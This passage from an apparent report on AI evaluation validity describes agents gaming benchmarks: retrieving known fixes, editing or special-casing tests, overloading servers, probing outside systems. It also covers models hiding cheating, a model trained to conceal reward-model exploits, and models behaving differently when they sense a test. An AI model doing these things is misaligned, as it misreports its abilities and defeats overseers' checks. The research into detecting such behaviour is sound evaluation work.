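The accuracy of the estimate limits how large a sum Claude's method can handle. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. For sums around a million, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 5 in a million, which is very hard for a rough calculation. A model would then need an additional method, such as working through the digits in groups or writing out the steps.

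An evaluator could test for this without access to the model's internals. If a model relies on an estimate of the sum and a last digit, many of its wrong answers should have the right last digit but be off by exactly 10 or 20 as the numbers get larger. Failing to carry would also often make an answer off by 10, so the test should include sums with no carrying.

| Network | Method found | Sums studied | Where to expect mistakes |
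|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's network | Adding angles | Every pair from 0 to 112 | Almost none, but it cannot accept other numbers |
| Zhong's pizza network | Midpoints on circles | Every pair from 0 to 58 | Nearly opposite numbers, if it has too few circles |
| GPT-J | Helix | Every pair from 0 to 99 | Larger numbers, even within this range |
| Llama 3 8B | Bag of heuristics | Numbers and results up to 1,000 | Problems where the rules give the right answer too little support |
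| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Estimate and last digit | Two-digit numbers | Sums too large for an accurate estimate |

The two small networks use methods that work for every question they can be asked. The language models' methods are harder to classify, because people can always give them larger numbers. All three language models in the table also received most of the numbers they were given as one token or very few. A model that reads each digit separately has to assemble the number first, and may add differently. The results therefore need checking before they are applied to newer models, especially since many of those can write out their working or run a program.

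### Good predictions without a coherent map

The arithmetic studies began with a correct answer and looked for the mechanism behind it, but researchers can also start with a mechanism the network ought to have and work out how a network with that mechanism would have to behave. Keyon Vafa and colleagues did this in 2024 with transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York, each consisting of a start, a destination and a series of turns. The networks almost always produced a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current position from their activations. By these two standards, they seemed to have learned a map of the city.

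Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks treated pairs of journeys as a real map would require. If two journeys to the same destination have reached the same junction, any onward route possible for one is possible for the other. If they have reached different junctions, some onward route should be possible for only one of them. The researchers took these requirements from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which is about simple computing machines.

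A network trained on the shortest routes recognised only about a tenth of the cases in which two journeys had reached the same place. The map reconstructed from its directions included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. When 1% of its turns were replaced with unexpected but legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from almost all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys coped much better with detours, probably because it had seen more of the unusual ways to cross the city.

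This is a clear case of a shortcut in navigation. It also shows the weakness of probes, because the network's activations contained the taxi's position, but the network did not use it as a person with a map would.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about planets. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

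*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, it should have needed only a little more training to predict forces too. The researchers gave it that training, but its force predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described those predictions. The formula it found was not Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

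The result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the taxi study. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and his description still predicts well. A network could likewise predict orbits by a sound method that doesn't involve forces. The experiment shows that good predictions of orbits don't imply knowledge of Newton's law. To find out whether the network's method is sound for predicting orbits, the researchers would need to test it on kinds of solar system unlike those in its training.

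### What inspection can miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then they found only a small part of the mechanism. Their substitute model does not match Claude exactly. It also takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so it does not explain why Claude attends to one word and not another. The researchers chose successful cases to publish, so their examples are a poor guide to how often inspection would work on a new question.

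A person who inspects a network can also make the test designer's mistake of assuming that every method will be a familiar one. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by looking at neurons and naming the patterns they recognised, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. They counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the rule passed 60%, and some important neurons had no pattern they could recognise.

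*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network doing multiplication with remainders turns it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Earlier researchers had looked for the waves that explain addition, found a confusing mixture of every frequency, and inferred that networks multiply by a less interpretable method. The later study used a form of analysis suited to multiplication, which made the pattern clear.

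With a divisor of 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. The number 5 is the remainder of 3⁵, and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁹, which leaves the same remainder as 3³ because the remainders repeat every six powers. That remainder is 6, the same as for 5 × 4 = 20. Researchers had missed the network's orderly method because they were looking for a different one.

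The details are incomplete even for addition. How a trained network uses its waves to compute the sum precisely is still a research question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Part of the paper's answer is that neurons with the same frequency are arranged symmetrically, so their errors cancel. If a two-layer network with one simple task still needs this much study, a complete account of a large language model is a long way off.

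Showing that a model has no other route to an answer is harder still, because evidence for the intended route does not rule out a shortcut beside it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model was therefore taking the intended two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But it also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which a simple association between the two cities could explain. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes for almost every prompt they examined.

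The same study included a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tested. One supposed flaw was that the system gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but it answered "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed the features connected with the flaws. Yet most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features, through a habit the model had apparently learned for recipes in general. Suppressing a cause can therefore change an answer even if it is not the main cause. The researchers also knew what the model had been trained to do, which an evaluator usually would not.

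Rare routes are easy to overlook. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 problems for each type of calculation to find the important parts of each model, and those parts accounted for 96% of its performance on other problems. If a model used a different route on one question in 1,000, a random sample of 100 questions would miss it about 90% of the time. The researchers also chose only problems that the model solved, which is sensible for explaining its successes but gives less evidence about its failures. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss calculations that matter for safety.

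None of these studies was designed to check a published benchmark score. They explained how models did narrow tasks, whereas a benchmark may contain hundreds of unrelated questions. An evaluator who could satisfactorily explain a quarter of the answers on a 400-question test would still have 300 left to explain, and those might well be the more complicated ones. Inspection is more practical for a few answers that another test has already made suspicious, such as correct answers that a model gives without seeing the question. The evaluator can look for the features that produced those answers, suppress those features to see whether the answers change, and check the result with a control experiment.

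## Records of agents solving tests in unintended ways

The software around an agent records each command and its result in a transcript, so an evaluator can see many of the agent's steps without looking inside the network. Evaluators need these records because an agent can pass a test in many more ways than a model that only answers questions can.

Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice exam, which can only pick an option, an agent can run code, search the web, and read or change files on the computer where the test takes place. One of those files may contain the answer. The grader usually checks only the end state. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and the project's code from before the fix. Epoch AI explains that the grader applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests, some that failed because of the bug and some that passed before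 and should still pass. The grade doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its changes, just as Thompson's procedure scored circuits only by their output.

### What NIST found in its transcripts

In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported on a search of CAISI's old transcripts for cheating. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, even if the agent broke no stated rule and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

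CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models as reviewers. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the procedure. Each reviewer received a transcript, its grade, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. It then rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases whose ratings averaged at least 5 across several reviewers, and people then checked every successful case.

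| Test | Intended task | Unintended solution | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Finding the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug | Switching off a check, or writing code that suits only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through one particular flaw | Overloading the server until it stops responding | 4.8% |

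These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which hides how unevenly the cases were spread. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, and all five cases of disabling checks or writing code for the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Those cases added 1 percentage point to that model's score. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so flaws in those tasks were largely to blame.

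Failed attempts were much more common, according to CAISI. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Several edited the SWE-bench tests, but this had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before marking. The low success rate of these attempts therefore partly reflects how well the designers had protected the benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently try more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

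### Coding tests that contained the later fix

CAISI found very few agents looking up later code, but the practice seems to have become more common with newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another test built from real projects. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report.

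Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the tests again. The table gives some of the scores, including those of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

| Test | Agent | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
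| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The leaks changed the ranking as well as the scores. On the multilingual test, Composer 2.5 was almost 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with open access and more than 4 points behind without it.

Without access to the fixes it had retrieved, Opus 4.8 probably still solved around three-quarters of those bugs, assuming that its other results stayed the same. The bugs made up 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 of its 87 points. If it had solved none of them unaided, its sealed score would have been about 32%, but it scored 73%.

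Sealing the test may also have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, so the leaked fixes may not account for the whole drop in the score. The gap also depended on the prompt. Agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An auditor reading a transcript has to judge whether the agent copied a fix or would have written the same one anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tasks impossible. It takes coding tasks that have a written description and a set of tests, and changes the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the correct count of numbers in a certain range is two, but the altered test expects three. An agent that follows the description must fail, so one that passes has departed from it.

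The researchers told the agents that the description took priority, that they must not modify the tests, and that they should stop and report any test that contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 76% of 349 impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On 103 shorter programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a test and returned the expected result, or that gave a different answer the second time they received the same input.

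The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting agents hand a faulty task to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates describe what agents do when they cannot pass the tests honestly. They do not show how many passes on ordinary tasks are dishonest, because an agent that can solve a task properly has less reason to cheat. An agent might also assume, as a programmer sometimes would, that a test is more up to date than the description about what the user wants, but the strict instructions made that assumption hard to justify.

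AISI once made a hacking task impossible by accident. An agent given the task wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports that it did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Search questions with a cheaper path

An agent can also miss the intended route without breaking any rule. Developers test research agents on questions that should take many web searches, with each search supplying a name or fact needed for the next. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe four ways in which an agent can get to the answer sooner:

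- **One page covers several clues.** A question described the origins of a holding company in Samoa, and a single search result gave its name along with several of the details.
- **One clue is enough.** Four clues pointed to a year, but a search for the first regular colour broadcasts on a US television network was enough to suggest 1951.
- **The question contains a searchable phrase.** A union leader's remark that people want to work, not protest, led straight to the name Jack Munro.
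- **The agent already knows.** Asked about a queen whose death followed a Roman civil war and a naval battle, an agent proposed Cleopatra before it had searched for anything.

The researchers express the difficulty of such a question as a lower limit on the number of searches. Call a set of clues sufficient if only one answer fits all of them. For an agent that has no relevant knowledge and does not guess,

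searches needed ≥ the smallest value of max(*E*, *D*) over all sufficient sets of clues

Here *E* is the fewest searches that could gather the evidence for a set of clues, and *D* is the number of searches that must run in sequence because each depends on what the previous one found. Suppose a designer plans ten linked searches, so *E* and *D* are both 10 for the full set. If one clue is enough and a search using only words from the question confirms it, *E* and *D* are both 1 for that clue, so the minimum for the whole question is one search, however many the designer planned.

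To make such paths rarer, Deng and colleagues chose obscure subjects, left out names and replaced exact facts with vaguer ones, such as "the second half of the nineteenth century" for 1863. When they removed these and other controls one after another in a test on 3,000 questions, an agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the average number of searches in its successful attempts fell from 92.3 to 30.7. Some of that change occurred because famous subjects and exact dates make a question easier by any route.

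A long search doesn't prove that a question is hard. On OpenSeeker, an older collection of questions, successful attempts averaged about 50 searches, but the answer first appeared after only two or three rounds of work. The agent may have spent the rest checking that answer or following false leads.

A librarian would also take these easier routes, which are a good way to find an answer. A high score on such questions is therefore good evidence that an agent can find facts, but weak evidence that it can sustain a long investigation.

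### Whether the instructions allow it

A single sentence in the instructions can determine whether an unexpected solution counts as ingenious or forbidden. The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5 describes a customer-service test in which the model had to apply an airline's written policy. The policy did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the test counted refusal as the correct response. Sometimes the model instead cancelled a booking and made a new one on the dates the customer wanted. In other cases it upgraded the customer to a class that allowed changes, then changed the flight.

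Both methods followed the policy as written, but the grader marked them as failures. Claude stopped using them when Anthropic added that the policy was meant to prevent every way of changing such a booking. Anthropic advises against using this part of the test to compare models.

A solution can follow the instructions and still invalidate a measurement. CAISI's *Background* argues that validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench did not require agents to use the specified flaw, so an agent that overloaded the server broke no such rule, but its success gave no evidence that it could exploit the flaw.

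Under the new instructions in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, an attempt fails if the agent does not use the specified flaw. The old instructions barred agents from looking up further details of a flaw, but the new ones let them download and inspect the target's source code, as human security researchers often do.

### How to score an unintended solution

An agent that finds the answer key has shown it can work out that a key might exist and get it, but not that it has the skill the test is meant to measure. Looking up an existing fix can be sensible at work, though it will not help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

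Suppose an agent properly solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Counting the cheating as failure gives a score of 50%. Leaving those tasks out gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The 50% score is too low if the agent could have solved some of the 20 properly. The 62.5% score is too high if it cheated mainly on the hardest tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating (METR, 2026).

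| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but here it published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row is very wide.

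Other evaluators score cheating differently depending on the circumstances. CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare and having the grader mark them as failures when it is common. Anthropic marked Opus 4.5's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as wrong when it confirmed that the model had found them online. Jain reports both the open and sealed scores.

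Closing the leak and repeating the task is often more informative than marking the answer wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a team of agents used unintended solutions on 11 questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points, even though the agents could answer eight of them without the leaks.

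### What a transcript can and cannot show

Transcripts are the most direct evidence of what an agent did. If a transcript shows an agent downloading a walkthrough and then submitting the string printed in it, readers don't have to infer the route from the agent's errors or rely on its own account. This matters because AISI's models often did not admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

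Someone still has to notice the suspicious step in a long record. Zhong and colleagues could measure how often automated reviewers notice violations, because every pass on an impossible task was a known violation. Reviewers based on two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a reviewer catches 42% of violations, we should expect the true number to be about 2.4 times the number it finds.

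In some of the missed cases, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task was to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The agent gave it priority and said this preserved compatibility with older software. The reviewer accepted the explanation, even though the change defeated the purpose of the task.

CAISI's reviewers also sometimes mistook a legitimate way of finding a secret string for a trick, and they became much more reliable once they could compare it with the intended solution. But a reviewer that flags every departure from the intended solution will also flag sound methods that the designer did not think of. CAISI used such overcautious reviewers to find possible cheating, then had people decide which cases were real.

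Even a perfect reviewer can judge only what the transcript contains. An agent that has memorized a fix from its training text can open the right file and type the correction, and the record will look like the work of an expert programmer. Deng and colleagues look for a related sign by checking whether an agent names the answer before any search result contains it, as happened with Cleopatra. This check would miss an agent that didn't write the name down until it had searched for supporting evidence, because it would appear to have found the answer there. To find out whether memory explains a score, evaluators need a control, such as bugs from private projects that the model cannot have seen.

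## Safety tests that a model passes for the wrong reason

An agent cannot fix a difficult bug merely because an evaluator is watching, so a pass on a capability test shows at least that the agent had some way of getting the answer. It is much easier for an agent to behave well just for a test. Evaluators also use safety tests to support claims about what a model will do when nobody is testing it.

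A model that is always careful and one that is careful only when a prompt looks like a test may be equally likely to pass, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even after a thousand passes. A failure is more useful because the evaluator has then seen the harmful behaviour.

The second model could behave this way without plotting anything. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model could learn to be careful with requests like those in its training without becoming careful in general.

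Safety claims also cover far more conversations than any test does. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with about 2,400 simulated investigations. If a model misbehaved in one investigation in 10,000, an audit of that size would miss the misbehavior about 79% of the time.

### Telling, saying and acting

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that someone is testing it. It may or may not say so or behave differently as a result, so researchers have to measure separately whether it can tell, whether it says so, and whether its behavior changes.

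AISI's results for two versions of Claude show that a model can be better at recognising evaluations yet mention them less often. When AISI asked the models whether an interaction was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned the possibility in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These figures come from AISI's summary in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. AISI tested an early snapshot of the model for three working days, and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final version.

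| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned evaluation without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the evaluation from a pair (guessing gives 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. A model that called every conversation an evaluation would recognise 100% of the evaluations, so the figure depends partly on how readily a model gives that answer. The summary does not include how often the models mistook real conversations for evaluations. Testing on pairs avoids this problem because each pair contains exactly one evaluation, and there the score rose only from 72% to 80%.

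Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from readiness to answer, gives a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose that each conversation seems more or less test-like to the model, and that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for real and simulated conversations. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs judged correctly)

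where z converts a share into standard deviations (for 80% it is 0.84). This gives 0.82 for Opus 4.5 and 1.19 for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had kept its predecessor's threshold for answering "evaluation", the improvement would have raised the rate for single interactions from 12.5% to about 22%. The rest of the rise would come from a greater readiness to give that answer.

The fall in spontaneous mentions doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, since pupils who know they are sitting an exam rarely say so. The rate of such mentions also varies with the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation in 11.4% of interactions in the system card, but AISI's longer report on earlier models, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), gives 26.5% without written reasoning and 36.3% with it.

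In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out that the rate of spontaneous mentions is only a lower limit on evaluation awareness. Asking the model afterwards does not solve this, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model did not have while working.

Researchers tested whether a model's activations could show that it recognised an evaluation when its written reasoning didn't mention it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a symbol to its answer when it took a prompt for an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The symbol marked which prompts the model had recognised. They then tried ten probes, 22 measures based on translating activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None could reliably predict the symbol.

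The model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated, it used the symbol on 94% of the HarmBench requests, so it was able to use the symbol there. This model seems to have recognised exam questions easily but mistaken most of the harmful requests for real ones.

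### Detection in 37 open models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell evaluations from real conversations. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 to its score, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

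A model can also pass a test of evaluation awareness by a shortcut. Many models relied on the format of the text to tell evaluations from real use, since evaluations often look like exam questions and real users usually write more casually. When the researchers included evaluations and real requests in both formats, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is almost exactly chance.

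The researchers also gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. One would expect this drop if the models behaved better when tested, but they complied with even fewer requests, 12.2%, when told that the situation was real. Perhaps these models become more careful whenever a prompt suggests that the answer matters, although telling a model that the situation is real may also sound like a test.

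Individual models reacted differently. Qwen2 7B complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was presented as hypothetical. A small DeepSeek model refused 16.5% of realistic prompts outright and 10.7% of hypothetical ones, but its compliance rate hardly changed because ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals. Across the experiments, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, a strong one between how well a model detects evaluations and how much the framing of a harmful request changes its response. Most of the other measures were only weakly related, and the researchers conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in real use.

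### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Models that mention a test tend to refuse more often, especially when they think it is a test of safety. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they provoked the most talk of testing. The model refused in 35% of runs when it did not mention a test, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its safety.

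When Zhuang and Aranguri compared runs of the same prompts, the model complied in 57% of runs where it suspected a test of ability and 25% where it suspected a test of safety. Comparing runs of the same prompts helps rule out the possibility that more blatant prompts might have caused both the suspicion and the refusals. A single rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of suspicion.

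Studies of whether awareness causes the refusals have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect from stated awareness in open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem altered activations linked to test awareness, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests or conformed to stereotypes. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, so an evaluator cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

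Anthropic tried a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's activations for two prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference was a pattern associated with testing, which they weakened while the model worked through simulated conversations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, above the level of the unaltered Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The model mainly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers.

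In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero. This is only partly reassuring, because weakening the pattern did not remove all awareness. In the blackmail test, spoken awareness almost disappeared, while the researchers' estimate of unspoken awareness fell but stayed fairly high. They made this estimate with a model that interprets activations, the type of tool that did not work reliably for Donnelly and colleagues.

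Another difficulty with such experiments is that the pattern researchers weaken may contribute to refusal directly. The model would then refuse less even if its beliefs about being tested made no difference. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in the open model QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested, then held their activity at the level they usually have in other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less.

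The researchers first looked at questions on which the model had not mentioned a test either before or after the change. Refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when they altered random neurons, so the loss of those mentions could not explain the fall. They then repeated the experiment while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which let them divide the fall among three causes.

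| Cause of the fall in refusals | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Loss of written text about being tested | 4% to 10% |
| Direct contribution of the same neurons to refusal | 48% to 57% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

The first and last rows are upper limits, and the estimates for the first are compatible with zero. Nobody has made the same division for Claude, so some of the extra misuse in Anthropic's experiment may have come from weakening refusal itself. Anthropic also weakened random patterns as a control, with little effect, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because random patterns would be unlikely to overlap with refusal in this way.

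### When recognition does no harm

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be useful when the model recognises it. If the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the model should be equally suspicious when users give it the same task in real use. A bank clerk who treats every odd withdrawal as a possible audit will also be careful with real fraudsters. Anthropic similarly suggests that wondering about whether it is being tested may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse.

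The argument fails if something other than the task reveals that it is a test, such as an artificial user or an implausible reply from a tool. Souly and colleagues therefore tried to make the simulation realistic. They started from Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the user and simulates the results of another model's commands, and added a system prompt and tools copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the tasks, they had a model summarise records of their own co-workers' work with Claude Code, turning each record into a task to run in the simulation.

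The models could hardly tell these simulations from the original records. The best, an early version of Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than chance. In a separate comparison on research sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like than standard Petri 74% of the time.

The sabotage tests still looked more like evaluations than the real records did, even in the improved simulation. A more realistic setting cannot make an unusual task look ordinary, and there may be no real records of models in the high-stakes situations that worry evaluators most. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

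Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged some cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. This result is stronger evidence about ordinary coding work than about situations where a model has an obvious chance to interfere with safety research. The real records also came from only one institute and one product.

Petri also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. When the tested model mentions an evaluation, the model running the test can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. An evaluator who counts only the final branch will then understate awareness. Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the final branch, all branches together and the average.

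Evaluators can also try to make a model act as if it were in real use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, only during evaluations, then suppressed this behaviour by altering the model's activations. They could check that the method worked because they knew how the model behaved outside evaluations. Evaluators testing an ordinary model are still trying to find that out, so they can't make the same check. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that the method could also accidentally weaken refusal.

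Sometimes it is best to draw no conclusion from a test result. Apollo Research, which tests models for alignment problems, saw nothing egregious in early versions of Opus 4.6, but the models mentioned evaluation very often. Apollo decided that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

### Passes that need no awareness

A model can get a good safety score without detecting that it is being tested. R-Judge, for example, measures whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in 571 records of agents at work, 52.7% of which are labelled unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the score a model would get by answering "unsafe" every time.

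R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Answering "unsafe" for every record gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so the F1 is 1.054 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. That is better than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The same constant answer gets only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe records.

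| Answers from | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 100% | 4% | About 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | About 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The approximate figures are calculated from others that Wang and colleagues report. Llama 3.1 8B called almost everything unsafe, yet its F1 was about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini, which was much better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the scoring flaw would also affect newer ones. An evaluator can correct it by reporting balanced accuracy, or the success rates on safe and unsafe cases separately.

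Llama 3.1 8B also had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent can score well by refusing the task or by trying it and failing. Incompetence doesn't fully explain the scores, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge but was among the least safe models. AgentHarm's ranking also agreed fairly well with a separate test of compliance with harmful requests (a correlation of 0.72). Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts would show which safe scores might disappear as models become more capable.

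A safety score can also add together several different tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests. Following Borsboom and colleagues, they reasoned that HarmBench can measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests only if such a tendency exists and causes the scores. In the simplest version of their statistical model, each AI model has one level of refusal, θ, and each request has a difficulty, *b*, and a sensitivity, *a*:

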